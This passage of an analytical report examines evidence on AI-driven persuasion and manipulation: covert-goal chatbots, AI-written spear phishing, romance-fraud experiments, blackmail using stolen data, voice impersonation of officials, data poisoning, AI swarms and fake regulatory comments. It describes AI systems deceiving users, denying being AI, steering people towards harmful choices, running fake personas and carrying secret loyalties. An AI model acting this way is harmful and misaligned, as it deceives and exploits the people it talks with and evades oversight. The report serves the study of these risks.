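Personalisation can also backfire. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026), a pair of studies of charity appeals, found that personalised messages raised more money than generic ones in one study but not in the other. In both, messages tailored to the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones. An attacker who guesses a target's traits from their posts will sometimes guess wrong, and the resulting message may then be less persuasive than a generic one.

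On this evidence, tailoring arguments to the reader makes a political conversation only slightly more persuasive. Criminals also use personal details to make a false story believable, for example by mentioning a colleague or a current project, or to make a threat frightening by citing a secret. None of these experiments tested those uses.

### How long does the effect last?

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues invited their participants to a follow-up in September 2026. In the three experiments on opinions, 2,782 people rated the proposals again, a median of ten months after the conversation. Among them, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. In the donation experiment, participants received another £1 about four and a half months later, and neither AI nor the canvassers had any detectable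 effect on how much they gave.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. If the 12.9-point effect had kept shrinking by 60% a month, almost nothing would have been left after ten months. The 1.9 points that remained therefore suggest that most of the fading happens early and that a small part of the effect lasts, although the two studies used different models and proposals. The true figure at ten months could be between 0.4 and 3.3 points.

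This fading matters more for some attacks than others. A political campaign that persuades voters in spring needs the effect to last until autumn, so it would probably have to contact them again. A fraudster needs the effect to last only until the victim transfers the money, and the extortionist who used Claude Code set deadlines of 48 to 72 hours. These experiments did not measure how the effect changes over hours or days, when a target might reconsider or talk to a friend.

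### From opinions to betrayal or payment

Persuading someone to sell their employer's secrets or pay a blackmailer is very different from persuading them to change a rating on a screen. The participants risked nothing by changing their ratings. An employee who hands over a password risks losing their job and perhaps going to prison, and has time to think about that before acting.

An AI's success at changing opinions may not predict its success at changing behaviour. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models ask 14,779 British adults to support one of eight real petitions. To sign, people had to give their names and email addresses on a separate website. Conversations with AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. But the combinations of model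 and instructions that changed opinions more did not consistently win more signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 in the first experiment and 0.18 in the second, and neither differed reliably from zero.

Instructing the AI to provide information about the issue was among the best of eight approaches for changing opinions but the worst for winning signatures. It raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for an approach that combined several methods. If AI's advantage over people comes mainly from the number of facts it can produce, that advantage might shrink when the aim is to make someone act. In the donation experiment, though, AI beat the canvassers by a wide margin using facts about what a gift would achieve, which suggests that the advantage doesn't disappear. The lack of correlation is also weak evidence. The experiments could have missed a moderate link,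 because one compared only 15 combinations and the other eight, and the effects on signing were fairly close together.

They also found that AI changed opinions mainly among people who did not yet support a petition, but increased signing mainly among those who already did. If the same is true of more serious acts, AI would be better at getting a resentful employee to act against their employer than at persuading a loyal one to do so. Choosing someone who is already resentful would then matter more than the quality of the argument.

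There is a little evidence on more personal matters. Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, asked 106 people to name a real decision they faced, such as whether to leave a job for a less stressful one. GPT-5 argued against the side each person leaned towards and shifted their stated views significantly more than a conversation about something else did. The researchers tracked opinions message by message and found that about half of the participants barely moved, while the rest shifted a lot early on and then partly drifted back. However, people who offer a decision for discussion may be unusually open to advice, and the researchers did not check what participants went on to do.

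Strongly held views may also be harder to change. In the debates run by Salvi and colleagues, GPT-4 with personal details about its opponent no longer had a statistically clear advantage on the topics where opinions were strongest, though each group was small. Loyalty to an employer or fear of prison is probably stronger than most people's views on the minimum wage, so it may be harder to overcome.

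A blackmailer would also have to overcome the distrust of a victim they have just threatened, whereas the participants had no particular reason to think that their partner meant them harm. Persuasion could still matter, because the victim's decision depends on what they believe the blackmailer will do. In the earlier example of a secret worth $100,000, the victim would pay up to $40,000 because they thought payment would cut the chance of exposure from 60% to 20%. If a conversation lowered the 20% to 7%, a shift about as large as AI's average effect on opinion, they would pay up to $53,000. But the victim would have to believe a criminal's promise, and thirty-seven claims supporting it may not help if the victim can't check any of them.

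The averages could also understate how useful AI is to an attacker. If a conversation with AI persuaded one employee in 500 to give up a password, the average effect would be 0.2 percentage points, far too small for any of these experiments to detect. Yet a company with 5,000 staff would lose ten passwords. The attacker would first have to get all 5,000 into a conversation, however, and if only 1% of them reported the approach, the company would receive 50 warnings. The experimenters paid people to take part, whereas a chatbot that covertly argued a case during everyday use would reach people who were already using it.

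## Does AI manipulation work outside a survey?

A company could instruct its chatbot to covertly argue for a position while people use it for other things. To test how well this works, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot and gave it to 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota (*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*).

### Eight weeks of hidden argument

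Participants first used the chatbot for four weeks to get to know it. For the next eight weeks, it argued against 1,422 participants' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It raised the subject only when it fit naturally, such as after a question about jobs or taxes, and kept to a sentence or two. Everyone else used an ordinary version. At the end, 632 of them had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income, while the remaining participants chatted about autumn.

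Eight weeks of hidden argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's views vary. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. On whether the government should pay every adult $1,500 a month, the hidden argument increased the share of people won over by 1 percentage point, which could be chance, and the open conversation increased it by 21 points.

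Velez and colleagues had expected nearly everyone in the hidden-argument group to see the argument, but after five weeks only a third had. They then added an economics news story and some suggested topics to the app. Even so, 40% of the group never saw basic income mentioned, and the chatbot raised it in only about 3.4% of conversations. The researchers had picked basic income partly because it comes up easily. Only 0.3% of conversations were about immigration and 0.04% about abortion, so a chatbot designed to argue about those subjects would have had even fewer chances to raise them.

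Low exposure explains only part of the result. The average effect is the share of people reached multiplied by the effect on each person reached:

0.034 ≈ 0.51 × 0.068

The researchers estimated that the hidden instruction exposed an extra 51% of people to an argument for the intended side, and that it moved those people by 0.068 standard deviations. Reaching everybody would therefore have doubled the average effect, but left it at about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The rest of the gap probably reflects how little the chatbot said. It wrote a median of 54 words about basic income per conversation, amid discussion of another topic, compared with 212 words in the open conversation. Repetition didn't make up for this, as the third of participants with the most openings heard more than twice as many arguments as the third with the fewest, but their views moved no further.

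A company could tell its chatbot to argue more often or at greater length, but users would be more likely to notice. Even with this restrained version, people in the hidden-argument group were slightly more likely than the control group to call the chatbot biased, and slightly less willing to keep using it.

An attacker who has picked one target doesn't have to wait for the subject to come up. A fraudster who wants an accountant to pay a false invoice can start the conversation and keep bringing it back to the invoice. A side experiment by Velez and colleagues gives some idea of how much such steering can change opinions. They paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot. For some participants, the chatbot had a similar hidden instruction to present social media favourably. Compared with a balanced discussion, this moved opinion by 0.168 standard deviations, about five times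 the effect of the hidden argument about basic income. Three weeks later, the effect was 0.101 standard deviations.

The fraudster's difficulty is getting the accountant to reply and keep talking without becoming suspicious. Velez and colleagues paid participants for each week in which they held at least ten conversations, but the accountant has no reason to talk to a stranger. An accountant who becomes suspicious may also warn the whole company, whereas a chatbot user may just switch to another product.

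### Hidden goals in policy, finance and health

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind did steer the conversation in their experiments. They ran a separate study on each of three subjects in Britain, the United States and India, nine in all, with 10,101 participants. Some participants talked with a version of Gemini 3 Pro that had a covert goal and instructions to use manipulative tactics. Others talked with a version that had the covert goal without those instructions and was told not to deceive anyone. The control group read one-sided cards.

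The policy task concerned a current national issue. In the finance task, participants divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one. In the health task, they chose between two food supplements. The table shows where the AI did significantly better than the cards.

| Task | Actions participants could take | Where AI beat the cards | Did instructions to manipulate help? |
|---|---|---|---|
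| Public policy | Sign a petition, or donate part of a bonus | Beliefs and petitions | No |
| Finance | Ask to see an adviser, or invest part of a bonus | Beliefs and investing | Only in strengthening existing beliefs |
| Health | Ask to see an adviser, or swap part of a bonus for a trial of the supplement | Reversing beliefs, and only with instructions to manipulate | Yes, in reversing beliefs |

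AI was most effective in finance and least effective in health, where the version with only a covert goal strengthened people's existing preferences less than the cards did. The health cards took the form of user reviews and were unusually persuasive, which made them harder to beat. Participants also found the model more repetitive on health than on the other subjects, possibly because of its built-in safeguards. The weaker result therefore doesn't necessarily mean that people are harder to manipulate about their health.

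In the policy studies, the researchers used another AI model to count eight manipulative cues, including appeals to fear and false urgency. At least one cue appeared in 30.3% of replies when the model was told to manipulate and in 8.8% when it had only a covert goal, but it was no more successful in the first case. Conversations with appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to change people's beliefs, while those that disparaged other groups or cast doubt on the person's surroundings were more likely to. These are only correlations, and the model may have appealed to guilt because the person was already resisting.

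Indian participants were more willing than British or American ones to act on health and policy, even though the conversations strengthened their beliefs less. Similarly, in the earlier petition experiments, the approaches that changed opinions most did not reliably produce the most signatures.

Research ethics prevented any test of serious harm. The funds, supplements and charities were invented, participants could lose only a small bonus, and the researchers explained the deception afterwards. The researchers also prevented participants from leaving the browser window during the study, so that they would not discover that the charities did not exist. Real targets can look up a charity or investment fund, or ask a friend about it, so the results may overstate a manipulator's influence over them. But the studies left out romance and companionship, where a manipulator might have more influence.

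### Does the manipulator need psychological tactics?

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked a similar question about everyday advice in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*. Their 233 participants considered either purchases, such as a fitness tracker, or emotional problems, such as a quarrel with a close friend. Each scenario had one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated the options, talked with OpenAI's GPT-4o for at least ten turns, and rated the options again.

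One version of GPT-4o tried to help participants, a second had a hidden goal of steering them towards a particular harmful option, and a third had the same goal plus a list of manipulation tactics from the psychological literature. The table shows how often participants switched to a harmful option.

| Version of GPT-4o | Purchases | Emotional problems |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 28.3% | 12.8% |
| Hidden goal | 61.4% | 42.3% |
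| Hidden goal and list of tactics | 59.6% | 41.5% |

The paper's abstract gives different figures for purchases, 35.8% with the helpful version and 62.3% with the hidden-goal version. The hidden goal therefore added 27 or 33 percentage points, depending on which figures are used. In both subjects, the list of tactics made no clear difference.

Giving the model a list of tactics may have made the manipulation easier to spot. In the purchase scenarios, 29% of people who talked with the model given both a hidden goal and listed tactics mentioned signs of an ulterior motive without being asked, compared with 13% of those who talked with the model given only the hidden goal. Still, more than three-quarters of participants in each group called the model helpful. An attacker apparently needs little knowledge of psychology, because the model can generate its own tactics for pursuing a goal.

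These purchases were imaginary and the products had no brand names, so participants had no money at stake and no reputation to go on. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) used a real but small choice. In two experiments, 2,012 regular e-book readers each picked a book to keep. One chatbot had instructions to push sponsored titles, and the researchers asked participants afterwards which books it had promoted. On average, 17.9% of the titles people named were sponsored, counting anyone who noticed no bias as zero. When the chatbot also had instructions to conceal its aim, the average fell to 9.5%.

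Good judgement may not be enough protection. In an experiment reported by the University of Bayreuth (2026), biased AI investment advice steered even people who would have chosen the best option on their own away from it. The economists who ran the experiment concluded that telling customers they are dealing with an AI is not enough, because what matters is whose interests the advice serves.

### A week of friendship

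Some frauds depend on a relationship that lasts much longer than any of these conversations. In romance-baiting, a fraudster befriends or courts a stranger by text for weeks, then persuades them to invest in a fake cryptocurrency scheme. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed 145 people who had worked in these operations in Southeast Asia, most of them trafficked into the work. In one division of about 300 people, 87% found targets and built their trust. Senior staff then took over to extract the money.

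All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards said that workers used ChatGPT every day. The workers used it to translate messages, improve their style and draft replies. None of the insiders described an operation that had automated the whole process of building trust. The main obstacle was cost, since forced labour was still cheaper than AI.

Gressel and colleagues tested whether AI could do that part of the work. Participants texted with two new acquaintances on WhatsApp for seven days. One was a university staff member with six hours of training in the fraudsters' methods. The other was an AI system that imitated human texting habits and denied being an AI when asked. The participants believed both were people. On the last day, each acquaintance asked them to install a harmless app. Of the 22 participants who finished, 46% installed it for the AI and 18% for the human. They also trusted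 the AI more and sent it 70% to 80% of their messages.

The percentages represent about ten people who agreed to the AI's request and four who agreed to the human's, so the gap would have halved if three fewer had agreed to the AI's. The AI recommended a productivity app and the human a puzzle game, and some participants may have found the productivity app more useful. The staff were also weak competition because they chatted as part of their ordinary jobs, whereas a real fraudster may have months of practice and may face violence for missing a target. The researchers told participants to spend at least 15 minutes a day with each acquaintance, so the experiment did not test whether a stranger could get their attention.

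The experiment does show that an AI can pass as a human friend for a week, even with people who have doubts. Several participants wondered whether they were talking to a machine, but accepted its excuses. One asked directly, believed the answer and later said, "I can't believe my new friend wasn't real." After the researchers revealed that one of the two was an AI, 20 of the 22 correctly picked out which, so there were apparently clues that few people had acted on until they had a reason to look.

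The insiders expected people to keep control of the final stage, when a victim hesitates over a large payment and one mistake can waste weeks of work. The experiment can't show whether the insiders are right, because installing a free app is a much smaller step than handing over savings.

### One email, one click

In a phishing email, an attacker poses as a trusted sender to get someone to click a link or reveal a password. Spear phishing tailors the email to the recipient. The attacker asks for much less than in romance-baiting, and researchers can test spear phishing on people at work by sending harmless links. The table compares two such experiments by the share of people who clicked. *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) reports the smaller experiment, and *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large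 Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) reports the larger.

| Experiment | People | Tailored by AI | Tailored by humans | Not tailored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heiding and colleagues | 101 | 54% | 54% | 12% |
| Czybik and colleagues | 7,741 | 10.0% | 24.2% | 3.7% to 4.1% |

Heiding and colleagues found that tailored emails written by AI did as well as those written by human experts, and that having a person help the AI raised the click rate only to 56%. But they split 101 people into four groups of about 25, so the true rate for any of the tailored emails could be some 20 points higher or lower. The results first appeared in December 2024, so the experiment is older than its publication date suggests.

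Czybik and colleagues sent emails to the staff of a German university. Small open models, running on the researchers' own computers, searched the web for each person's email address, summarised what they found and wrote a message. For comparison, a senior researcher wrote 100 tailored emails by hand, spending seven minutes on each. The human emails did more than twice as well as the AI ones. But only 99 of the human emails were delivered, so their true success rate could be from about 16% to 33%.

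The AI emails were far cheaper, at about $0.03 each, or $0.30 per click at a 10% click rate. If the human writer earned $30 an hour, each handwritten email would cost $3.50, or about $14 per click. A criminal who wants as many clicks as possible would therefore use AI, but one targeting a particular executive might still write the email by hand.

Czybik and colleagues report that tailoring emails nearly tripled the click rate, but the effect was probably smaller. They sent tailored emails only to people with public information online, and most of the untailored ones to people without any. They also sent untailored emails to 600 people who did have public information, and those people's click rates averaged 6.8% for the email written by AI and 4.9% for the one written by a person. Among people with public information, tailoring therefore raised the click rate by a factor of roughly 1.5 to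 2. The untailored emails also had different subjects, a staff survey and a password reset, so some of the remaining difference may come from the subject rather than the personal details.

More public information about a target did not make the tailored emails more effective. They fooled 12.7% of the people with the least public information and 6.3% of those with the most. People with a large public profile may receive more unsolicited email and be warier of it. The models also used slightly less of a long profile in the email. Stronger models might make better use of the extra detail.

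Real attacks could do better or worse than the test emails did. BIFOLD's *AI Goes Phishing*, a summary from the research institute behind the study, argues that they would do better, because the models were simple and the staff had been trained and warned. But the university had also set its spam filter to let the emails through, which an attacker can't arrange. The experiment also did not measure how many people would have gone on to type in a password after clicking.

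In a third experiment, *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) studied why personal details sometimes backfire. They asked 180 American workers for details of their jobs and had GPT-4o write phishing emails to them. The first level of detail named only the workplace, the second added the person's name and job title, the third their responsibilities, and the fourth a colleague and a shared project. With each extra level, the odds that people said they would click rose by 28%, so they were about twice as high at the fourth level as at the first. But wrong or vague details made people suspicious, as did requests through an unusual channel.

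These participants knew that every email was fake and only said what they would do. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) also measured judgements instead of clicks, because attacking real people with their own social media data would be hard to justify.

Francia and colleagues also found that, as detail increased, people who would not click became less likely to report the email and more likely to delete it. That could help an attacker as much as the extra clicks, since one report can lead a company to block the remaining emails. If an attacker needs only one person in an organisation to click, and people decide independently, a 90% chance of success requires about 62 emails at a click rate of 3.7% and about 22 at 10%. Tailoring therefore gives a company fewer chances to notice the attack, though the untailored campaign would probably have succeeded too.

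### Which settings favour the attacker?

Attackers do best when they ask for something specific. A phishing email only has to persuade someone for the few seconds before they click. The chatbot that argued about basic income didn't ask people to do anything, and any effect it had could be detected only if it lasted until the next survey.

The experiments don't show how much long contact helps a manipulator. Participants in the basic income experiment used the same chatbot for twelve weeks and were hardly persuaded. In the romance experiment, nobody made the request on the first day, so we can't tell whether the week of friendship made people more likely to agree. The best evidence is that romance-baiting gangs assign most of their workers to building trust, which would waste money if victims handed over their savings to strangers just as readily. Long contact is probably worth the cost for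 a large request but unnecessary for one as small as a click.

The evidence for trust is slightly better. Participants in the romance experiment trusted the AI more and did more of what it asked, although the same friendliness could have caused both. In the basic income experiment, people who had trusted the chatbot beforehand moved almost three times as far as those who had not, but the difference could be due to chance.

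None of these experiments compared people who could consult someone else with people who could not. Fraudsters evidently think this matters, because they move promising targets from dating sites and social media to private messaging apps. Gressel and colleagues describe this move as the start of isolating the victim, and it also takes the conversation away from the platform's own checks. An employee who receives a suspicious email can ask the colleague whose name appears in it, but a person being blackmailed over a secret may have no one they are willing to ask, and so may already be isolated without the blackmailer doing anything.

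## How could states and political factions use AI against officials and institutions?

Criminals mostly want money, but a state or a political faction may want an official's vote, signature or silence. It could blackmail the official, feed them false information, or make them believe the public wants something it doesn't. Officials are harder targets than the volunteers in persuasion experiments, because they have staff who check messages and some idea of who might want to influence them. But an attacker may need to succeed with only one of them.

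### Leverage over an official

In 1964 the FBI sent the civil rights leader Martin Luther King an anonymous letter threatening to expose his extramarital affairs, as Democracy Now!'s *The FBI vs. Martin Luther King* (2014) recounts. The letter came with a compromising recording from a Washington hotel room. According to Stanford University's King Institute, King's staff thought the letter was meant to encourage him to kill himself to avoid embarrassment. King suspected the FBI, and Snopes' *Did the FBI Send MLK a Letter Telling Him To Kill Himself?* reports that a Senate committee confirmed this more than a decade later.

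The FBI chose Martin Luther King Jr. as a target, recorded his private life, picked out the most damaging parts and sent him a threat. King held no public office, but a state could follow the same steps against someone who did. The FBI's operation took a lot of skilled labour because agents had to plant microphones and listen to the recordings.

The threat failed. King stayed in public life and accepted the Nobel Peace Prize that December, while the FBI's director, J. Edgar Hoover, went on approving covert operations to discredit him with donors, church leaders, officials and the press. The earlier rule for when giving in is the less harmful choice helps explain why King resisted. The demand was for his life, or at least his career, and he had little reason to think that giving in would stop the attacks, because Hoover had just publicly called him the "most notorious liar in the country".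 AI can't make a promise of silence more believable when it comes from an open enemy.

AI could do much of the listening and reading needed to find compromising material, and states already hold large stores of stolen personal data. In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management disclosed that hackers had taken background-check records on 21.5 million people. American officials blamed China. Applicants for security clearances fill in long forms about their debts, drug use, mental health and foreign contacts. In 2024 US agencies announced that Chinese state hackers, in a campaign known as Salt Typhoon, had stolen call records from American telephone companies and intercepted the private communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics.

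A blackmailer can't threaten to tell the government what an applicant has already disclosed on a clearance form, but could threaten to tell a spouse or a newspaper, who may not know. Call records can point to things a person has told nobody, even though they don't show what was said. In *Evaluating the privacy properties of telephone metadata*, Mayer, Mutchler and Mitchell (2016) inferred from call records that one volunteer had a heart condition and another owned a semi-automatic rifle. A blackmailer could use a language model to combine clearance forms with call records, for example to find an official with large debts who has started calling a casino.

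A state may not need AI for this because, as Carlini and colleagues noted, states already have the resources. After the personnel breach, the Washington Post reported that the CIA had withdrawn officers from the US embassy in Beijing. The worry was that China could compare a list of embassy staff with stolen State Department records and see who was missing from the records, which doesn't require a language model.

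Analysts' time has always limited how many people a state can watch. The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 full-time staff in 1989, roughly one for every 180 inhabitants, and still depended on informants. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, argues that governments often have legal powers they don't fully use because they lack staff, and that cheap AI labour would let them watch more people and enforce laws selectively against opponents.

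If an analyst needs an hour per record, reading all 21.5 million personnel records would take 10,750 years of full-time work. If each record is 30,000 tokens long, DeepSeek V4 Flash could read them all for about $142,000 at the off-peak price given earlier.

The model would make mistakes. Suppose one person in 1,000 has a secret that would give the state real leverage, and the model finds 80% of these people but also wrongly flags 2% of everyone else. It would flag about 447,000 people, of whom only 4% would have such a secret. Checking them would take about 220 analyst-years, compared with 10,750 to check the whole workforce. On these invented figures, AI would let an agency with a few hundred analysts search an entire government workforce in a year. It would make much less difference to an agency studying twenty ministers, because a small team could already do that.

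The later steps still depend on people. Someone has to approach the official, make the threat believable and keep the official obedient, perhaps for years, without the official confessing to the security services. Each approach could expose the operation, so a list of targets ten times as long would not lead to ten times as many blackmailed officials.

No state is publicly known to have used AI to find leverage over an official, and no blackmail based on the personnel records has come to light. This is weak evidence that neither has happened, because the blackmailer and the victim both want to keep successful blackmail secret. Proof that the FBI had written to King, for example, emerged only when Senate investigators examined the bureau's conduct.

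### Impersonating officials

An attacker with no leverage over a decision-maker can pretend to be someone the decision-maker trusts. The attacker needs a way to reach the target, a convincing voice or writing style, and a request that the target will grant without checking. AI mainly helps with imitating the voice, and there are usually hours of recordings of senior politicians to copy.

In May 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that someone had impersonated Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, in messages and calls to senators, governors and business executives. Some heard a voice that sounded like hers. The impostor asked one person for a list of people the president might pardon, and in another case asked for money. Some recipients became suspicious when the impostor asked questions that Wiles should have been able to answer.

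Weeks later, someone imitated the voice and writing style of the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, on the messaging app Signal. According to a State Department cable obtained by the Washington Post, the impostor contacted three foreign ministers, a US governor and a member of Congress. Officials told the Associated Press that the attempts had failed and were not very sophisticated. Even so, the impostors in both cases reached very senior people, which is often the hardest part of deceiving a stranger.

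Two other cases have clearer outcomes. In September 2024 Ben Cardin, who chaired the US Senate's foreign relations committee, joined a video call with someone who looked and sounded like Dmytro Kuleba, until recently Ukraine's foreign minister. The caller pressed him on charged questions, such as whether he supported firing long-range missiles into Russia. Cardin thought this out of character, ended the call and told the authorities. In early 2025 fraudsters imitated the voice of Italy's defence minister, Guido Crosetto, and asked rich business people for money to free kidnapped journalists. Massimo Moratti, the former owner of the football club Inter Milan, sent nearly €1 million, which police later traced and froze.

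The difference may be what the impostors asked for. The false Crosetto gave Moratti a reason for haste and secrecy, and Moratti could send the money on his own. Cardin knew how the real Kuleba talked about policy. A senator also can't change a country's policy alone during a call, so even if Cardin had been fooled, the request would still have faced questions from staff and colleagues. An impostor who wants a secret or an embarrassing remark has an easier task, because the target can reveal the secret or make the remark in one conversation.

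AI may not have been essential. In 2023 two Russian pranksters called Italy's prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, posing as an African politician, and she told them that there was a lot of fatigue over the war in Ukraine. Ordinary acting was enough, apparently because she did not know the politician's voice well. Voice cloning matters more when the target knows the voice, and it lets people with no talent for mimicry try. In none of these cases is an impostor known to have changed a government decision, and nobody has publicly established who was behind the Wiles and Rubio calls.

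### Steering the AI that officials consult

Officials increasingly ask AI systems for advice. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said in 2025 that he often used chatbots for a second opinion. An attacker who could influence the answers could manipulate officials without impersonating anybody.

Forethought describes a scenario in which most officers in an army consult the same AI system. Plotters hack it so that it tells every officer at once that a coup has broad military support and can't be stopped. Forethought also considers a "secretly loyal" system, which a developer has trained to serve one person while appearing to serve its users. Such a system could give that person's opponents bad advice on technical and strategic questions.

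A shared AI adviser is a greater danger than many separate ones because, if it is compromised, all its users receive compromised advice. Suppose nine members of a committee each consult a different system, and each system independently has a 10% chance of being compromised. Most of the committee would receive compromised advice in about one case in 1,100. If all nine used the same system, this would happen in one case in ten.

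Experiments support parts of this idea. In the Bayreuth study, biased AI advice steered even good decision-makers away from the best investment. Forethought cites research in which models learned to hide their goals until they had a chance to act on them. It also cites a test in which auditors with access to a model's training data found its hidden goal, while a team that could only question the model did not.

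However, Davidson said in AXRP's *46* (2025), a podcast interview about the coup research, that it would be very hard to get away with a well-hidden loyalty using the AI of the time. Employees or customers might test for it, and the training records might survive. Someone might also invent a better test years later and run it on a stored copy of the model.

Outsiders who can't alter a model directly may try to change the text it draws on. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the "Pravda" network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites that copies the same articles across hundreds of web addresses. The sites are awkward to use and have few human visitors, which suggests that they are meant mainly for the software that collects text for AI systems.

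Researchers disagree about whether this works. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported in March 2025 that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) found false claims in only about 5% of 416 answers from four chatbots. The chatbots cited the network mostly on obscure questions that few reliable sources had covered. The two studies used different questions, so both results could be right. An official who asks about a well-known treaty is probably safer than one who asks about a rumour from a small town near the front line. Neither study tested whether a false answer changed anyone's decision.

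### Faked public pressure

Politicians pay attention to what voters seem to want, and voters pay attention to each other. A state, party or company can exploit this by inventing supporters. It creates false identities, gets them accepted in real communities, has them promote the same message in different words, and waits for real people or officials to respond.

Schroeder and colleagues think groups of AI agents could do this much better than older networks of fake accounts. They define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents with lasting identities and memories. The agents pursue a shared goal, vary what they write, adapt to people's reactions, work across several platforms and need little human supervision.

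Platforms have often caught fake accounts because many of them post similar text at similar times. AI agents that write differently from one another and post at different times would avoid this pattern. They could also test many versions of a message and spread whichever got the best response. Schroeder and colleagues argue that a swarm of such agents could make an opinion look popular with several groups that normally disagree. People would then treat a thousand posts from one operator as independent judgements.

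An operator could also use a swarm to coerce a politician or journalist by flooding them with abuse that looks like spontaneous public anger. The target might leave public life before anyone realises that the abuse was organised. This punishes people for speaking out, even though the operator makes no specific threat and no promise to stop.

Schroeder and colleagues present these harms as possibilities that depend on how platforms and governments behave. In 2016 Russia's Internet Research Agency, a company that ran fake accounts, tried to influence Americans on Twitter. In the best measurement from before generative AI, researchers found that the campaign had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout, and that 1% of users accounted for 70% of the exposure to its posts. Schroeder and colleagues reply that human operators were slow and expensive, and that the campaign also aimed to spread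 distrust, which those measurements might miss. But labour may not have been the main obstacle. The users who saw the posts were mostly strong Republicans, who needed little persuading, and writing more posts would not by itself have reached anyone else.

### What real campaigns have achieved

Some organisations have already built parts of such a system. Leaked documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese company, describe software that collects social media data, profiles individuals and produces tailored propaganda through realistic false identities. The company had gathered information on at least 117 members of the US Congress and more than 2,000 other American public figures. Researchers at Vanderbilt University, who described the documents in August 2025, said that GoLaxy had worked on campaigns in Hong Kong and Taiwan but that they had no evidence of one in the United States. GoLaxy denied running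 such campaigns. The documents may exaggerate, since company documents are often meant to impress customers, and a profile of a politician doesn't show that anybody used it.

AI companies can see more of what operators do, though mostly on their own services. In April 2025 Anthropic reported that a commercial operator had used Claude to run more than 100 false political identities for several clients. Claude wrote posts and decided when each account should like, share or comment on other people's posts. The accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real ones, but none of their content went viral. The operator seemed to prefer a steady presence to sudden popularity, so the lack of viral posts doesn't prove the operation failed. Anthropic did not measure whether the accounts changed anyone's mind.

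OpenAI reported in May 2024 that it had stopped five covert campaigns linked to Russia, China, Iran and Israel. It rated them on a six-point scale measuring how far a campaign spreads beyond its own accounts, and none scored above two. In July 2024 the US Justice Department announced action against 968 X accounts belonging to a Russian network, whose operators had used AI to create profiles of fictitious Americans. The number of accounts found does not show how many people read their posts.

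These reports may show low reach partly because campaigns that fool people, or that run on open models no company can monitor, are less likely to be caught. But a campaign that swayed many people would probably leave some trace in the behaviour of real users. The evidence so far shows that operators use AI to run false identities, but not that this has changed an election or a government decision.

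### Comments that nobody wrote

Regulators may be easier to reach than voters, because many have to invite public comments and accept whatever arrives. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on whether to repeal rules on internet providers. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. Without using language models, a campaign funded by the broadband industry produced about 8.5 million of them, and a single 19-year-old student submitted 7.7 million for the other side.

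AI makes fake public comments harder to recognise. In 2019 Max Weiss, a student at Harvard, used an early language model to send 1,001 comments to a federal website about a health insurance proposal in Idaho. They made up more than half of the 1,810 comments received, and people who tried to tell them from genuine ones did no better than chance. Weiss then told the agency and withdrew them. For *The potential impact of emerging technologies on democratic representation* (2023), Kreps and Kriner sent about 32,000 emails to more than 7,000 US state legislators. The legislators answered 17.3% of the emails written by people and 15.4% of those written by AI. These similar rates suggest that most offices could not tell the difference, but they don't show that the emails changed any votes.

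In a more recent case, a regional air-quality agency in southern California was considering rules to phase out gas-powered heaters. The Los Angeles Times reported in 2026 that more than 20,000 opposing comments had come through CiviClick, a company that sells AI-assisted campaigning software. When the agency contacted a few of the supposed senders, at least three said they had not written the comments. The board rejected the rules by seven votes to five. This is the closest any of these cases comes to a changed decision, but the comments may not have decided the vote, since industry groups had also lobbied openly against the rules. The agency also contacted too few people to establish how many of the 20,000 senders had agreed to take part.

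An attacker can very cheaply distort a simple count of public comments by submitting fake ones. Suppose 1,000 people comment on a proposal and 60% support it. If an attacker adds 5,000 opposing comments, apparent support falls to 10%. If each fake comment cost $0.03, the same as an AI-written email in the German phishing experiment, the attacker would spend $150.

American federal agencies are supposed to weigh the arguments in comments instead of counting them, which makes this kind of flood less useful. It can still delay a decision, because officials have to read the comments and answer any significant new point. Elected or politically appointed boards may be more impressed by the number of comments.

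### The cost of being found out

People dislike political campaigns that use AI to contact them, which might discourage some factions from using it. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026) surveyed 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain. Each participant named an issue they cared about and read about a campaign with the opposite view. The campaign planned to use either a human or a chatbot to contact people, and aimed either to inform them or to change their minds.

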